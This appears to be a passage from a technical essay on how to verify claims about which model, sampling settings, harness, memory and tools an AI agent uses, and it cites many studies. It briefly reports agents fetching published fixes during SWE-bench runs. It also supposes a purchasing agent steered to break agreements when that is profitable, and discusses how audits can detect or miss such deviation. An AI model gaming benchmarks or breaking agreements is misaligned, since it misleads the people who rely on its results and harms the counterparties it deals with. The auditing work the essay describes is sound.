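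An error message at least shows that a setting is restricted, but OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to many services, silently drops the three parameters for Claude Opus 4.7. A harness can then send and log a temperature of 0.2 while the model runs at the default. Something similar may have happened to De Marzo and colleagues, who list a temperature of 0.2 for all nine of their models, including GPT-5 mini. According to the developers' table, reasoning models of this kind generally don't accept a temperature setting. A log should therefore record the setting that took effect, if the service reports it, as well as the one the harness sent.

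When the operator fixes the temperature, honest agents on the same model can't differ in that setting, so the claim can omit its value. This works only if the operator keeps the temperature constant, which a pinned model ID doesn't guarantee.

### Kimi K2 on different services

Moonshot AI releases the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies host them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI reported that K2 performed inconsistently across these services and that users had no easy way to check, and it published a test for comparing them. Moonshot AI also sells access to K2, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but anyone can run the test.

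After the release of the K2 Thinking model, users kept reporting strange benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes "a significant portion" of these cases to wrong decoding parameters. In response, the company enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own service. It also made the service check that the user's software correctly passes back the model's earlier reasoning.

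This didn't explain everything. On one benchmark, Moonshot AI saw a stark contrast between a third-party service's results and its own, and after testing various providers it called such differences "widespread". It gave no figures for individual providers, so it is unclear how much they differ.

The company then built the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released together with Kimi K2.6. The verifier first checks whether a service enforces the required parameters, and runs the benchmarks only if it does. Each benchmark targets a likely fault. Two test for errors in how the service prepares images. A set of mathematics problems requires very long answers, because damage from quantization, or from bugs in the server's store of intermediate results, may not show in short ones. Another benchmark tests tool calls, and the last is a full coding task. The evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers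 with eight GPUs each.

Moonshot AI publishes its own scores for three of the benchmarks, along with the settings it used. Its score on the mathematics problems, for example, is 98.4 percent, averaged over 32 attempts at temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and an output limit of 98,304 tokens. A provider that scores much lower at the same settings can conclude that something other than those settings is wrong.

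### Chat templates and constrained output

The tool-call test led to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a detailed account of what can go wrong even when the weights are right. It describes an attempt to use vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, to match Moonshot AI's own service with the released weights of a K2 model. Out of about 4,000 requests, the official service produced 1,286 successful tool calls and none in an invalid format, while the vLLM setup produced 218 successful calls.

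Most of the trouble came from the chat template, which joins the harness's messages into one text and marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The investigation found three faults:

1. The marker that opens the model's own turn was missing. The template needed an option to add it, but K2's files didn't declare that option explicitly, and for security reasons vLLM passes on only declared options. The prompt therefore broke off after the user's message, and the model carried on in plain text instead of calling a tool.
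2. vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure. The template expected plain text, so it printed the structure's code into the prompt.
3. vLLM expected each tool call to have an ID in the form `functions.name:index`. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead, often because the conversation history contained IDs in that style, and vLLM threw the whole call away. The official service avoids this by renaming the IDs in the history before the model sees them.

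After the repairs, successful calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. The table still shows 318 calls that failed the format check, nearly a quarter of the total. Some were calls to tools the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation.

On Moonshot AI's own service, a component called the Enforcer prevents such calls by constrained decoding. This uses the same rescaling as top-k, except that *S* contains the tokens that the required format allows next. The model may still give most of its probability to a forbidden tool, but the decoder can't pick it. The official service's perfect record on format therefore results from both the weights and the Enforcer, and someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the Enforcer.

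The vLLM setup used the right checkpoint throughout, so a claim that gave only the hash of the weights would have been true even while five out of six tool calls were missing. The main repair changed a configuration file in the model's repository, not the weights. A claim should therefore also name the exact version of the repository, as vLLM does when it tells users which copies of K2 to use.

The template should be in the configuration rather than only in the log, together with any rewriting of the history and any constraint on the output. According to vLLM, only the final sequence of token IDs shows for certain what the model received. If the server logs that sequence, an auditor can feed it to the model and check the answers without knowing the template. But a service that garbled every prompt would pass this check, because the garbled prompts would count as recorded input. If the configuration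 specifies the template, rewriting and constraints, the auditor can use the logged token IDs to check that the server applied them.

### Fixed values, ranges or defaults

A claim that gives λ only as "default settings" can be ambiguous, because the model's developer, the serving program and the harness may each have their own defaults. Defaults also change. For example, Anthropic raised the default effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, on the day it released Opus 4.7. An auditor can check a claim about defaults only if someone has recorded which default it means and its value on the day of the run.

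Exact values are better for settings with a few distinct options and large effects, such as the reasoning effort (stated with the model version, since the levels vary), the template and any format constraint. They are also better for a temperature that the developer requires, as Moonshot AI does. The configuration need not mention methods that leave the probabilities unchanged, such as exact speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

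In most cases, the reference configuration can specify a minimum for the output limit rather than an exact value, because a limit that no response reaches has no effect unless the harness tells the model about it. For example, the provider can promise at least 25,000 tokens and log every response that the limit cuts short.

Stating temperature as a range is practical because an honest provider can then adjust the setting without making its claim false. In the three-token example, however, a range from 0.5 to 1 allows any probability of cancelling between 0.016 and 0.090, which is too wide to check the agent against. If the log records the temperature at each step, two auditors will again compute the same distribution for every decision.

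The range would still allow the harness to keep the temperature at 0.5 while steel is expensive and switch to 1 when the price falls. In the example, this makes a cancellation almost six times as likely just when the furniture maker would profit from one, even though every logged value is within the range. To prevent this, the claim has to fix the harness's rule for picking the temperature, or the furniture maker has to promise one value for the whole deal.

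## The system prompt and the harness around the model

The furniture maker can change how its agent behaves by editing the system prompt or the harness, even if the weights, sampling settings and chat template stay fixed. The formula for the reference policy includes the harness only where it builds the context and parses the model's text. The harness's other rules affect later steps through what they add to the history.

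### What the harness does between one action and the next

Every request to the model starts with a preamble made up of the system prompt and the tool definitions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, counted 16,600 tokens of it in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Any sentence in the preamble can shift the probability of any later action, and sentences can conflict. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a web-search benchmark with instructions to return a blank if the agent couldn't find the answer, while the harness had instructions to return something anyway and set a field to "false". Some models then submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

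The tool definitions determine which actions are possible. If the purchasing agent has no tool for cancelling an order, it can't cancel one directly. Liu and Han saw the effect of one permission, web access, when they tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. In early runs the agents had that access, and in 71 percent of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access.

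The way a harness presents its tools can also change the outcome. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, hid a medical agent's tools behind a search function. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would find a tool and then call it by name, but the harness accepted only calls made through a wrapper. The harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 episodes on one set of tasks, and the model used three times as many tokens to reach the same score.

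If the harness can't find a valid action in the model's text, it has to give up or ask again. Suppose it asks again with the same context until the text is valid. If *m* is the probability of malformed text and $\pi(a)$ the probability that one attempt produces action *a*, the agent takes that action with probability

$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{1 - m}$$

This keeps the valid actions in the same proportions, but a harness can also retry some actions and not others. In the earlier three-token example, the purchasing agent cancels with probability 0.090 at a temperature of 1. If the harness rejects the first cancellation and draws once more, the agent cancels only if both draws are cancellations, which has probability 0.008. The harness often adds an error message before the second attempt, which also changes the context.

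Responses that hit the output limit need a similar rule. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's trials on 447 tasks ended on a cut-off response, and 33 of those trials failed.

Long tasks can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. The harness can then stop the task, or it can shorten old material, delete it, or have a model summarize it. If the trimming removes the message in which the purchasing agent promised not to cancel, the model computes its next action as if there had been no promise. Wang and colleagues built a harness that capped each request at 65,536 tokens. When they switched off its summarizing, the history exceeded the cap in 67 of 72 browser episodes with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the success rate fell from 44 percent to about 5 percent.

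Some harnesses hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate series of model calls with its own prompt, and show the main model only the result. If a sub-agent summarized the supplier's emails and left out a cancellation penalty, the main model would choose its next action without that fact. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a sub-agent for searching code raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks, by about 2 points, enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

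A run ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when it reaches a limit on turns or time. In Wang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 clinical calculation episodes under a harness called ZeroClaw, but usually produced an answer under Codex and Claude Code. On two of the study's four kinds of task, the harnesses mostly differed more in how often they delivered an answer than in how good the answers were. For example, a purchasing agent that runs out of turns before it sends its acceptance loses the deal, even if its reasoning was sound.

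### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

From early March 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected Anthropic's kit for building other agents and its Cowork product. The API was unaffected, so a developer who called the same models from another harness would have seen no change.

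1. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
2. On March 26, it released a change meant to save money when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it went on deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept calling tools without any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
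3. On April 16, together with the release of Opus 4.7, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the line on April 20, and says that the damage came from this line in combination with other prompt changes.

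The causes were hard to separate because each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and it appeared only in resumed sessions. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the company's engineers, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The last of the three fixes came almost seven weeks after the first change.

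Anthropic had the source code and the weights throughout. An outside auditor who looked only at the agent's behavior would have had a much harder time. But all three changes altered the requests that Claude Code sent to the model, which carried the effort level, the system prompt and, in affected sessions, an instruction to clear old reasoning. Anyone with copies of these requests from before and after the changes could have found the differences by comparing text, without measuring answer quality.

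### The same model under different harnesses

Published estimates of how much the harness matters range from almost nothing to most of a model's score. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard run by the company Morph, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro under SEAL, a standardized harness, and 55.4 percent under Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models under SEAL. The two harnesses differ in several respects, though, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public data of this kind can't show which component is responsible.

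The widest gap comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues completed 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks, they compared a specialized harness with a generalist one that uses the same kind of tools and prompts everywhere. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort scored 54 percent with the specialized SWE-Agent and 6 percent with the generalist, according to the leaderboard's page *o4-mini Low (April 2025)*. At high reasoning effort, it scored 50 and 2 percent, according to *o4-mini High (April 2025)*. The specialized harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark.

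Part of such a gap can come from the grading. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined HAL's airline customer-service benchmark, where the generalist trailed a specialized harness by 13 points on tasks that involve the database. The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the generalist often closed its conversations in a way that didn't count. The grader had scored only 51 percent of the generalist's episodes, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded all of them, the two tied. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error. Liu's correction doesn't cover the 48-point gap, which comes from a different benchmark, but it is a good reason to check the individual runs behind any large figure.

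The same harness can help one model and hinder another. In December 2025, the HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent under the team's harness on a test of reproducing scientific results, and 78 percent under Claude Code. Opus 4.1, an earlier model from the same company, scored almost 10 points higher under the team's harness than under Claude Code. The team was unsure why. Perhaps the newer Claude models are better tuned to Claude Code, or perhaps detailed instructions that had helped weaker models interfered with a stronger one.

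A controlled experiment found smaller differences in success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each, with largely identical system prompts and a limit of 15 minutes per task. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and all but the largest difference were well within the range of chance. (A second table in the paper, which sorts the failures by type, implies a largest gap of 10 points.)

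In the same experiment, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose (1.15 million versus 28,000). The number of turns was similar, so Vats and Golev suspect that most of the gap comes from the amount of text per turn or from how each harness counts tokens. The counting explanation is plausible because Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which looks too low for an agent that normally has to resend its instructions and history each time.

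The harnesses also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK accepted plausible but wrong solutions in six trials with one model and eight with the other, while the other two harnesses never did. An auditor who used this behavior to identify the model would have identified the harness instead.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of one harness that differ in how they handle context and stalled work. The control version shows the model the full transcript and stops when the context window is full. The other version starts shortening old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It leaves the four newest results whole and keeps only the beginning and end of older ones, with a length cap that halves each time a result's age doubles. It also tells the model to try something else when the model repeats a failing command, and guards against a few predictable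 command errors. The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved with each version.

| Context window, in tokens | Full transcript | Shortened results and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, three other models also solved more tasks with the second version, and one of them, Devstral, went from 22 to 53. Lewis ran each task once per version and used weights compressed to 4 bits. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the shortening and the warnings, but the pattern in the table suggests that the shortening caused most of the improvement, since warnings about repeated commands should help in a large window too.

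Experiments with one run per task can't separate the effect of a harness from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models under three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness reversed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Changing the model reversed 26 percent. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models.

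*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) compares harnesses on 413 software issues. With a Qwen model, two harnesses solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Judging by Liu and Han's reruns, running the same harness twice could produce a good part of that difference.

Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of the cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

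### Why the effects differ

Context pressure explains some of the disagreement. The trimming rule determines whether the agent can finish when the window is tight, but it seldom applies when the window is large. At the models' normal window sizes, the commercial and open-source harnesses that Wang and colleagues tested summarized the context in only 2 to 5 percent of episodes.

A harness component helps only if it makes up for something the model does badly. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) finds that a planning step raises the success of weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly lowers cost and slightly reduces success. Ready-made tools help models that use the command line poorly, while models that use it well do better with the command line alone. Training can also fit a model to one harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned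 on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

Wang and colleagues measured how far the answer depends on the task. They ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and split every average score into parts:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ the effect of model *m*, $\beta_h$ the effect of harness *h*, $\gamma_{mh}$ the extra effect of pairing them, and ε the difference between repeated runs σ. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance, the harness for 12, the pairing for 12 and differences between runs for 18. On questions about long patient histories, where the agent has to find old evidence and bring it into the context, the harness and the pairing together accounted for 40 percent.

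The result also depends on which models and harnesses the researchers choose. In an experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. The ratio is this high partly because they picked models for their nearly equal coding scores, and harnesses that ranged from one with no error recovery to one with checks at every step. They also counted six reversals in the ranking of models, but three of these depend on a difference of half a point.

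The ratio of the variance caused by the harness to the variance caused by the model can depend heavily on which models are compared. In Wang and colleagues' data on the patient histories, the harness caused 0.64 times as much variance as the model across all five models, and 1.45 times as much across three of them.

### Whether naming the model identifies anything

Someone could conclude from all this that "I run model X" is an empty statement. The argument would go as follows:

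1. An agent's actions come from the model and the harness together.
2. With the model fixed, a change of harness alters behavior as much as a change of model does.
3. A label identifies an agent only if agents that share the label behave more alike than agents that don't.
4. Agents that share only a model fail this condition, so naming the model identifies nothing.

Premise 1 is true because the reference policy depends on the harness *H* and the system prompt *s* as well as the weights θ. On its own, the premise shows only that the model's name does not fully specify the reference policy.

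Premise 2 holds in some cases but fails as a general rule. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, ranged from 33.9 percent under one harness to 49.6 percent under another. Zhang and colleagues defend a version of the premise limited to long tasks and models of similar strength, and they accept that better models still matter. However, the same survey finds that newer models generally score higher on Terminal-Bench than older ones. In Wang and colleagues' full set of models, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness did on every kind of task.

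Premise 3 is reasonable, but model names largely satisfy it. Liu and Han compared which files an agent edited in two attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The average was 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 for a different harness and 0.74 for a different model. The gap is small but detectable, and the share of reversed outcomes was twice as high for a change of model. In Anthropic's classified-ads market, the choice of model also affected prices more clearly than instructions to bargain hard did. The conclusion in step 4 therefore doesn't follow. The supplier can infer something about the agent's behavior from the model name, though far too little to fix a reference policy.

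The cost of a task depends on both the model and the harness. The model determines the price per token, which varies widely. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The harness affects how many tokens the agent uses. In Liu and Han's runs on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8 percent more with Claude Opus 5.5.

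The harnesses in these benchmark comparisons were all meant to complete the task, and none had a system prompt telling the agent to break an agreement when doing so would be profitable. The small differences between them therefore don't show how far a provider could deliberately steer an agent. A provider might be able to make an agent break agreements by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

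### Fixing the prompt and the harness in a claim

If the claim is meant to cover the agent's conduct, the configuration should contain the system prompt word for word. A summary such as "standard purchasing instructions" could omit the sentence that caused the cancellation. If the furniture maker wants to hide its instructions from the supplier, it can still show them to an arbitrator. Details that change with each deal, such as the date, can be treated as recorded input if the configuration fixes the template into which the harness inserts them. The furniture maker can vouch only for the text it sends, because the model's operator may add its own instructions.

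The harness is harder to specify because it changes so often. Popular coding harnesses put out more than two releases a day, according to figures that Liu and Han cite, so a claim that names one release may soon be out of date. Most updates probably make little difference to success. In another study they cite, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain in score, although token use nearly doubled. When Liu and Han tested a year-old release of Claude Code, the number of hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. But even an update meant as a routine saving can be faulty, as the one on March 26 was.

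A workable compromise is to fix the rules that can change the agent's actions and log the exact release for each run. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure form called the Harness Card that covers most of these rules. For the purchasing agent, the rules would include the list of tools, the retry conditions, how the harness trims the history, any sub-agent prompts, and the limits on turns and time.

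An auditor can check these rules more strictly than the model's own choices, because most of a harness is ordinary software. Using the replay method that Haeberlen and colleagues designed for servers, the auditor can feed the logged model outputs and tool results back into the harness and check that it sends the model the same requests. This would work for Lewis's shortening rule, which always gives the same result for the same transcript, but not for a summary written by a model, which is sampled like any other model output.

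Replay also shows why the claim has to state the harness's rules as well as its release. If the purchasing agent had run on the release with the bug, a replay on that release would delete the same reasoning at every turn and match the log. The agent would have complied with a claim that names only the release, but not with one that says the harness deletes old reasoning once after a long pause.

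## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

Even if the furniture maker keeps the system prompt and the harness's rules fixed, its purchasing agent can behave differently from one week to the next, because much of what the model reads comes from other sources, such as a search engine, a file of notes on earlier deals, or a price-checking tool that another company runs. If these sources are part of the agent, a claim about the agent has to specify them. If they are part of its environment, the claim can leave them unspecified, but the auditor needs a record of what they supplied.

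### Four criteria and where they disagree

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its actions, has a standard rule for where the agent ends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, counts anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, even a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles. The rule doesn't depend on what the agent knows, since someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

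Researchers have adapted the rule to language agents. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) classifies a component by who else can change it. It treats Wikipedia as external because other users may edit it unexpectedly, but counts an offline copy that only the agent may write to as internal memory. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) stays closer to the textbook. It includes a compiler or a knowledge base in the environment because the agent can't alter it, but excludes working memory and prompts because the agent can edit them.

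Persistence and authorship are two other plausible criteria. A component might belong to the agent if it outlasts a single session, or if the agent or its provider wrote it. The table applies all four criteria to the bolt deal, and a "yes" means the component counts as part of the agent. The table assumes that other companies wrote most of the indexed documents and that outside contractors can edit the repository.

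| Component | Control: can only the provider or its agent change it? | Persistence: does it outlast the session? | Authorship: did the provider or its agent write it? | Textbook rule: can the agent change it at will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen document index | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Live search results | No | No | No | No |
| Notes the agent writes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
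| Instruction file in a shared repository | No | Yes | In part | Only with write access |
| Another company's tool or agent | No | Yes | No | No |

The four criteria give the same result only for the search results and the notes, and even that doesn't settle what a claim should fix. All four place the notes inside the agent, but a claim that fixed the notes' contents would become false as soon as the agent wrote another note. The textbook rule places the system prompt outside the agent, although one sentence in the prompt could determine whether the agent keeps its agreements.

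*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a much wider view, in which an agent's working intelligence is spread across its weights, memory stores, skills, tools, monitoring and runtime limits. This may well be right about where an agent's competence comes from, but it would be unworkable as a definition of the agent in claims about it, because changing any of these parts would make the claims false.

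Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment differently for different purposes. In an exercise about driving, they ask whether the driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the pedals, the torque on the tires or the choice of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that moving the boundary can change what a theorem guarantees about a program, even if the program behaves identically. For example, a program that learns to play video games usually shrinks the screen image first, and this step can be counted as part of the program or part of the game.

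In Jiang's smallest example, two equally likely situations give rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner, which can't tell them apart, predicts 0.5 for both. If the environment merges the two situations, only one situation exists, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard bound guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the learner merges them, its prediction is wrong in both situations, and the same bound guarantees only −0.5. Similarly, a provider's choice of boundary changes what its claim guarantees but not what its agent does, so the boundary should go where an auditor can use it.

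### Fixed in the configuration or recorded as input

Engineers who build replay tools for debugging have a practical way to separate a system from its environment. They draw a boundary around some state and computation, record every input that crosses it and all nondeterminism inside it, and re-execute the rest. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) describes this method for a tool called rr, which puts the boundary between ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. *A Particular Bug Trap*, on replay with virtual machines, adds that the boundary has to be precise because the tool must record all data that enters.

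This leaves two proper ways to treat a component of an agent. It can be *fixed*, meaning the configuration *c* names an exact version and the auditor supplies an identical copy. Or it can be a *recorded input*, meaning the harness logs the text the model received, as part of the history $h_t$, and the auditor replays that text without asking whether the source would return it again. A component should be fixed if the claim is meant to cover it and the auditor can get the same version later. Wrongly fixing a component causes a different problem from wrongly recording it.

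Suppose the configuration lists "web search" as a fixed component, but the log omits the results. The auditor repeats the agent's query, gets different pages and computes the probability of a cancellation from a context the agent never saw. An honest provider could then fail the check because a steel merchant had updated its website since the agent's search.

A component that is in neither place makes deviation impossible to prove. Suppose the purchasing agent cancels orders like this one with probability 0.09 if its notes are empty, and 0.6 if they contain the sentence "this supplier often ships late". It cancels five out of ten such orders. Five or more cancellations would occur in about one in a thousand sets of ten orders if the notes were empty, but in about five out of six sets if they contained the sentence. If nobody recorded the notes, the furniture maker can claim that the sentence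 was there, and the auditor can't refute it. A provider that had secretly replaced model X could make the same claim, and an honest provider couldn't prove that it hadn't replaced the model.

The opposite error is to record something that the claim should fix. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) measures the effect of this error on software tests. Its system logs each point where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision, and can replay some of these points from the log while running others with new code. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the code of six tools with safety checks, such as a cap on refunds. A test that replayed every tool's answer from the log caught none, because the tools never ran. A test that ran the tools live caught 51, including every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through. The models in these tests were simulated, but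 the lesson doesn't depend on them. If the furniture maker's system prompt is only a recorded input, a replay will match the log even when the prompt contains an order to cancel whenever steel gets cheaper.

Replay also depends on developers marking every source that can vary. In Chawla and Koul's system, an unmarked call runs live during the replay, and the check misses it. A harness that reads a notes file at startup without marking the read would have this flaw.

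Replay can't show that a recorded input is genuine, for agents or for ordinary servers. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) assume that an agent's host may tamper with anything the agent receives. For many tools, they propose a notarized transcript of the encrypted connection, which lets an auditor confirm that a logged answer came from the named server, though not that the answer was correct. A notarized call typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary one.

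### A frozen document index and live search

Suppose the furniture maker keeps a searchable collection of suppliers' catalogues and steel standards, last updated on June 1. The configuration can specify the collection's version, the search program and the number of passages each search returns. The auditor can then rerun the agent's searches and check the logged passages. The logged passages alone would be enough to replay the model's decision, but they wouldn't show whether the furniture maker had removed the supplier's cancellation terms from the collection before the deal.

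An agent's performance can depend heavily on which version of the documents it is given. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents documentation for two software libraries. With documentation for the correct version, the agents passed 65.9 percent of the Matplotlib tasks and 75.6 percent of the Torch tasks. With documentation only for other versions, they passed 52.7 and 37.8 percent, which is worse than with no documents (58.7 and 71.1 percent). An auditor who saw only the low Torch score might suspect a weaker model. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) isolates the effect of the documents by keeping the weights constant, changing the document collection, and comparing the resulting differences with those between repeated runs on one collection.

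Live search results have to be recorded because they change over time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated web searches for the same 2,000 questions after about three months, the top three pages had an average overlap of 0.47 for one set of questions and 0.40 for the other. Overlap here is the number of pages in common divided by the number of different pages in both lists, so two lists that share two pages score 0.5. The scores were lower still when the order of the pages counted. The system that used these pages to judge answers still kept its error rate below the target, which suggests that the new pages were about as useful as the old ones. That is reassuring for someone who relies on the answers, but an auditor still needs the exact text that the model read.

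Repeating a search can also fail outright. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites change in ways researchers can't control, and that anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs interfere with automated visits. A claim can therefore specify the search service and the rules for using it, while the log records the results and the text of every page the agent opened. If a router switches models in response to retrieved text, the auditor also needs that text to check the switch.

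### Memory, and an audit that varied nothing else

The purchasing agent wrote its notes itself, so a log that goes back to the first deal already contains all of them, and the auditor needs nothing more. A log that starts with the bolt deal has to include a copy of the notes as they were when that deal began.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents a tool for agent experiments that splits memory into four parts: the contents, how the harness retrieves records for a given turn, how it turns them into text, and how that text reaches the model. The same division works for a claim about an agent. The contents are recorded input, while the other three parts are rules of the harness and belong in the configuration, along with any rule about when the agent may write or delete a note. If these rules were left out, the furniture maker could have the harness retrieve only complaints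 about late deliveries without changing the configuration, and the agent would be biased against every supplier.

Hagar used the tool to measure the effect of the contents alone. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The system prompt stayed the same throughout. For each question, a search tool always returned the same ten articles, and a second tool opened stored copies of them. The conditions differed only in memory. The control had none, and in each of the other nine the model received a brief fact about the user in a hidden message just before the question, with no instruction to use it. Hagar ran each combination of model, question and condition ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs. Each run with a memory had a matching control run with the articles in the same order.

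| What the agent remembered about the user | What Hagar measured | Average change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher is among the first three sources cited | +33.0 percentage points |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points |
| Is a Republican | Political balance of the first three sources, from −1 (left) to 1 (right) | +0.125 |
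| Is a Democrat | Same | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and suspects problems with the election | Same | +0.123 |
| Same | An article with a false or conspiratorial claim appears among the sources | +6.3 points |

A shift of 0.125 is like replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. Hagar's placebo memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", had no detectable effect, so the changes came from the content of the memories rather than from having a memory at all.

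The averages conceal large differences between models. When the memory named a right-leaning publisher, the share of GPT-6 Luna's answers with that publisher among the first three sources rose from 8 to 58 percent. An auditor who couldn't see the memory could easily mistake the answers with and without it for those of two different models. The memory about distrust raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the false or conspiratorial articles from 24 to 54 percent, while the three OpenAI models never cited one. No standard correction for memory would therefore work across models, so the auditor has to replay the actual text of the memory.

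The experiment covers five questions on one subject, and its memories are much shorter than those that build up in commercial products. Hagar's tool also runs on a minimal open-source harness and doesn't reproduce any commercial product, so the sizes of these effects may be different for a purchasing agent. Still, the experiment establishes that a single remembered sentence can greatly change what an agent does when nothing else changes.

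### Instruction files, remote tools and other agents

Many agents, especially coding agents, load instruction files from the project folder they work in. Zhang, Song and colleagues tested whether the file's name matters by giving the coding agent Claude Code the same rules in either `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. They ran nine tasks four times with each name. The agent obeyed the relevant rule in 32 of 36 runs with `CLAUDE.md` and in 14 of 36 with `AGENTS.md`, because Claude Code ignores `AGENTS.md`. Some of the 14 may be runs where the model would have complied without any rule.

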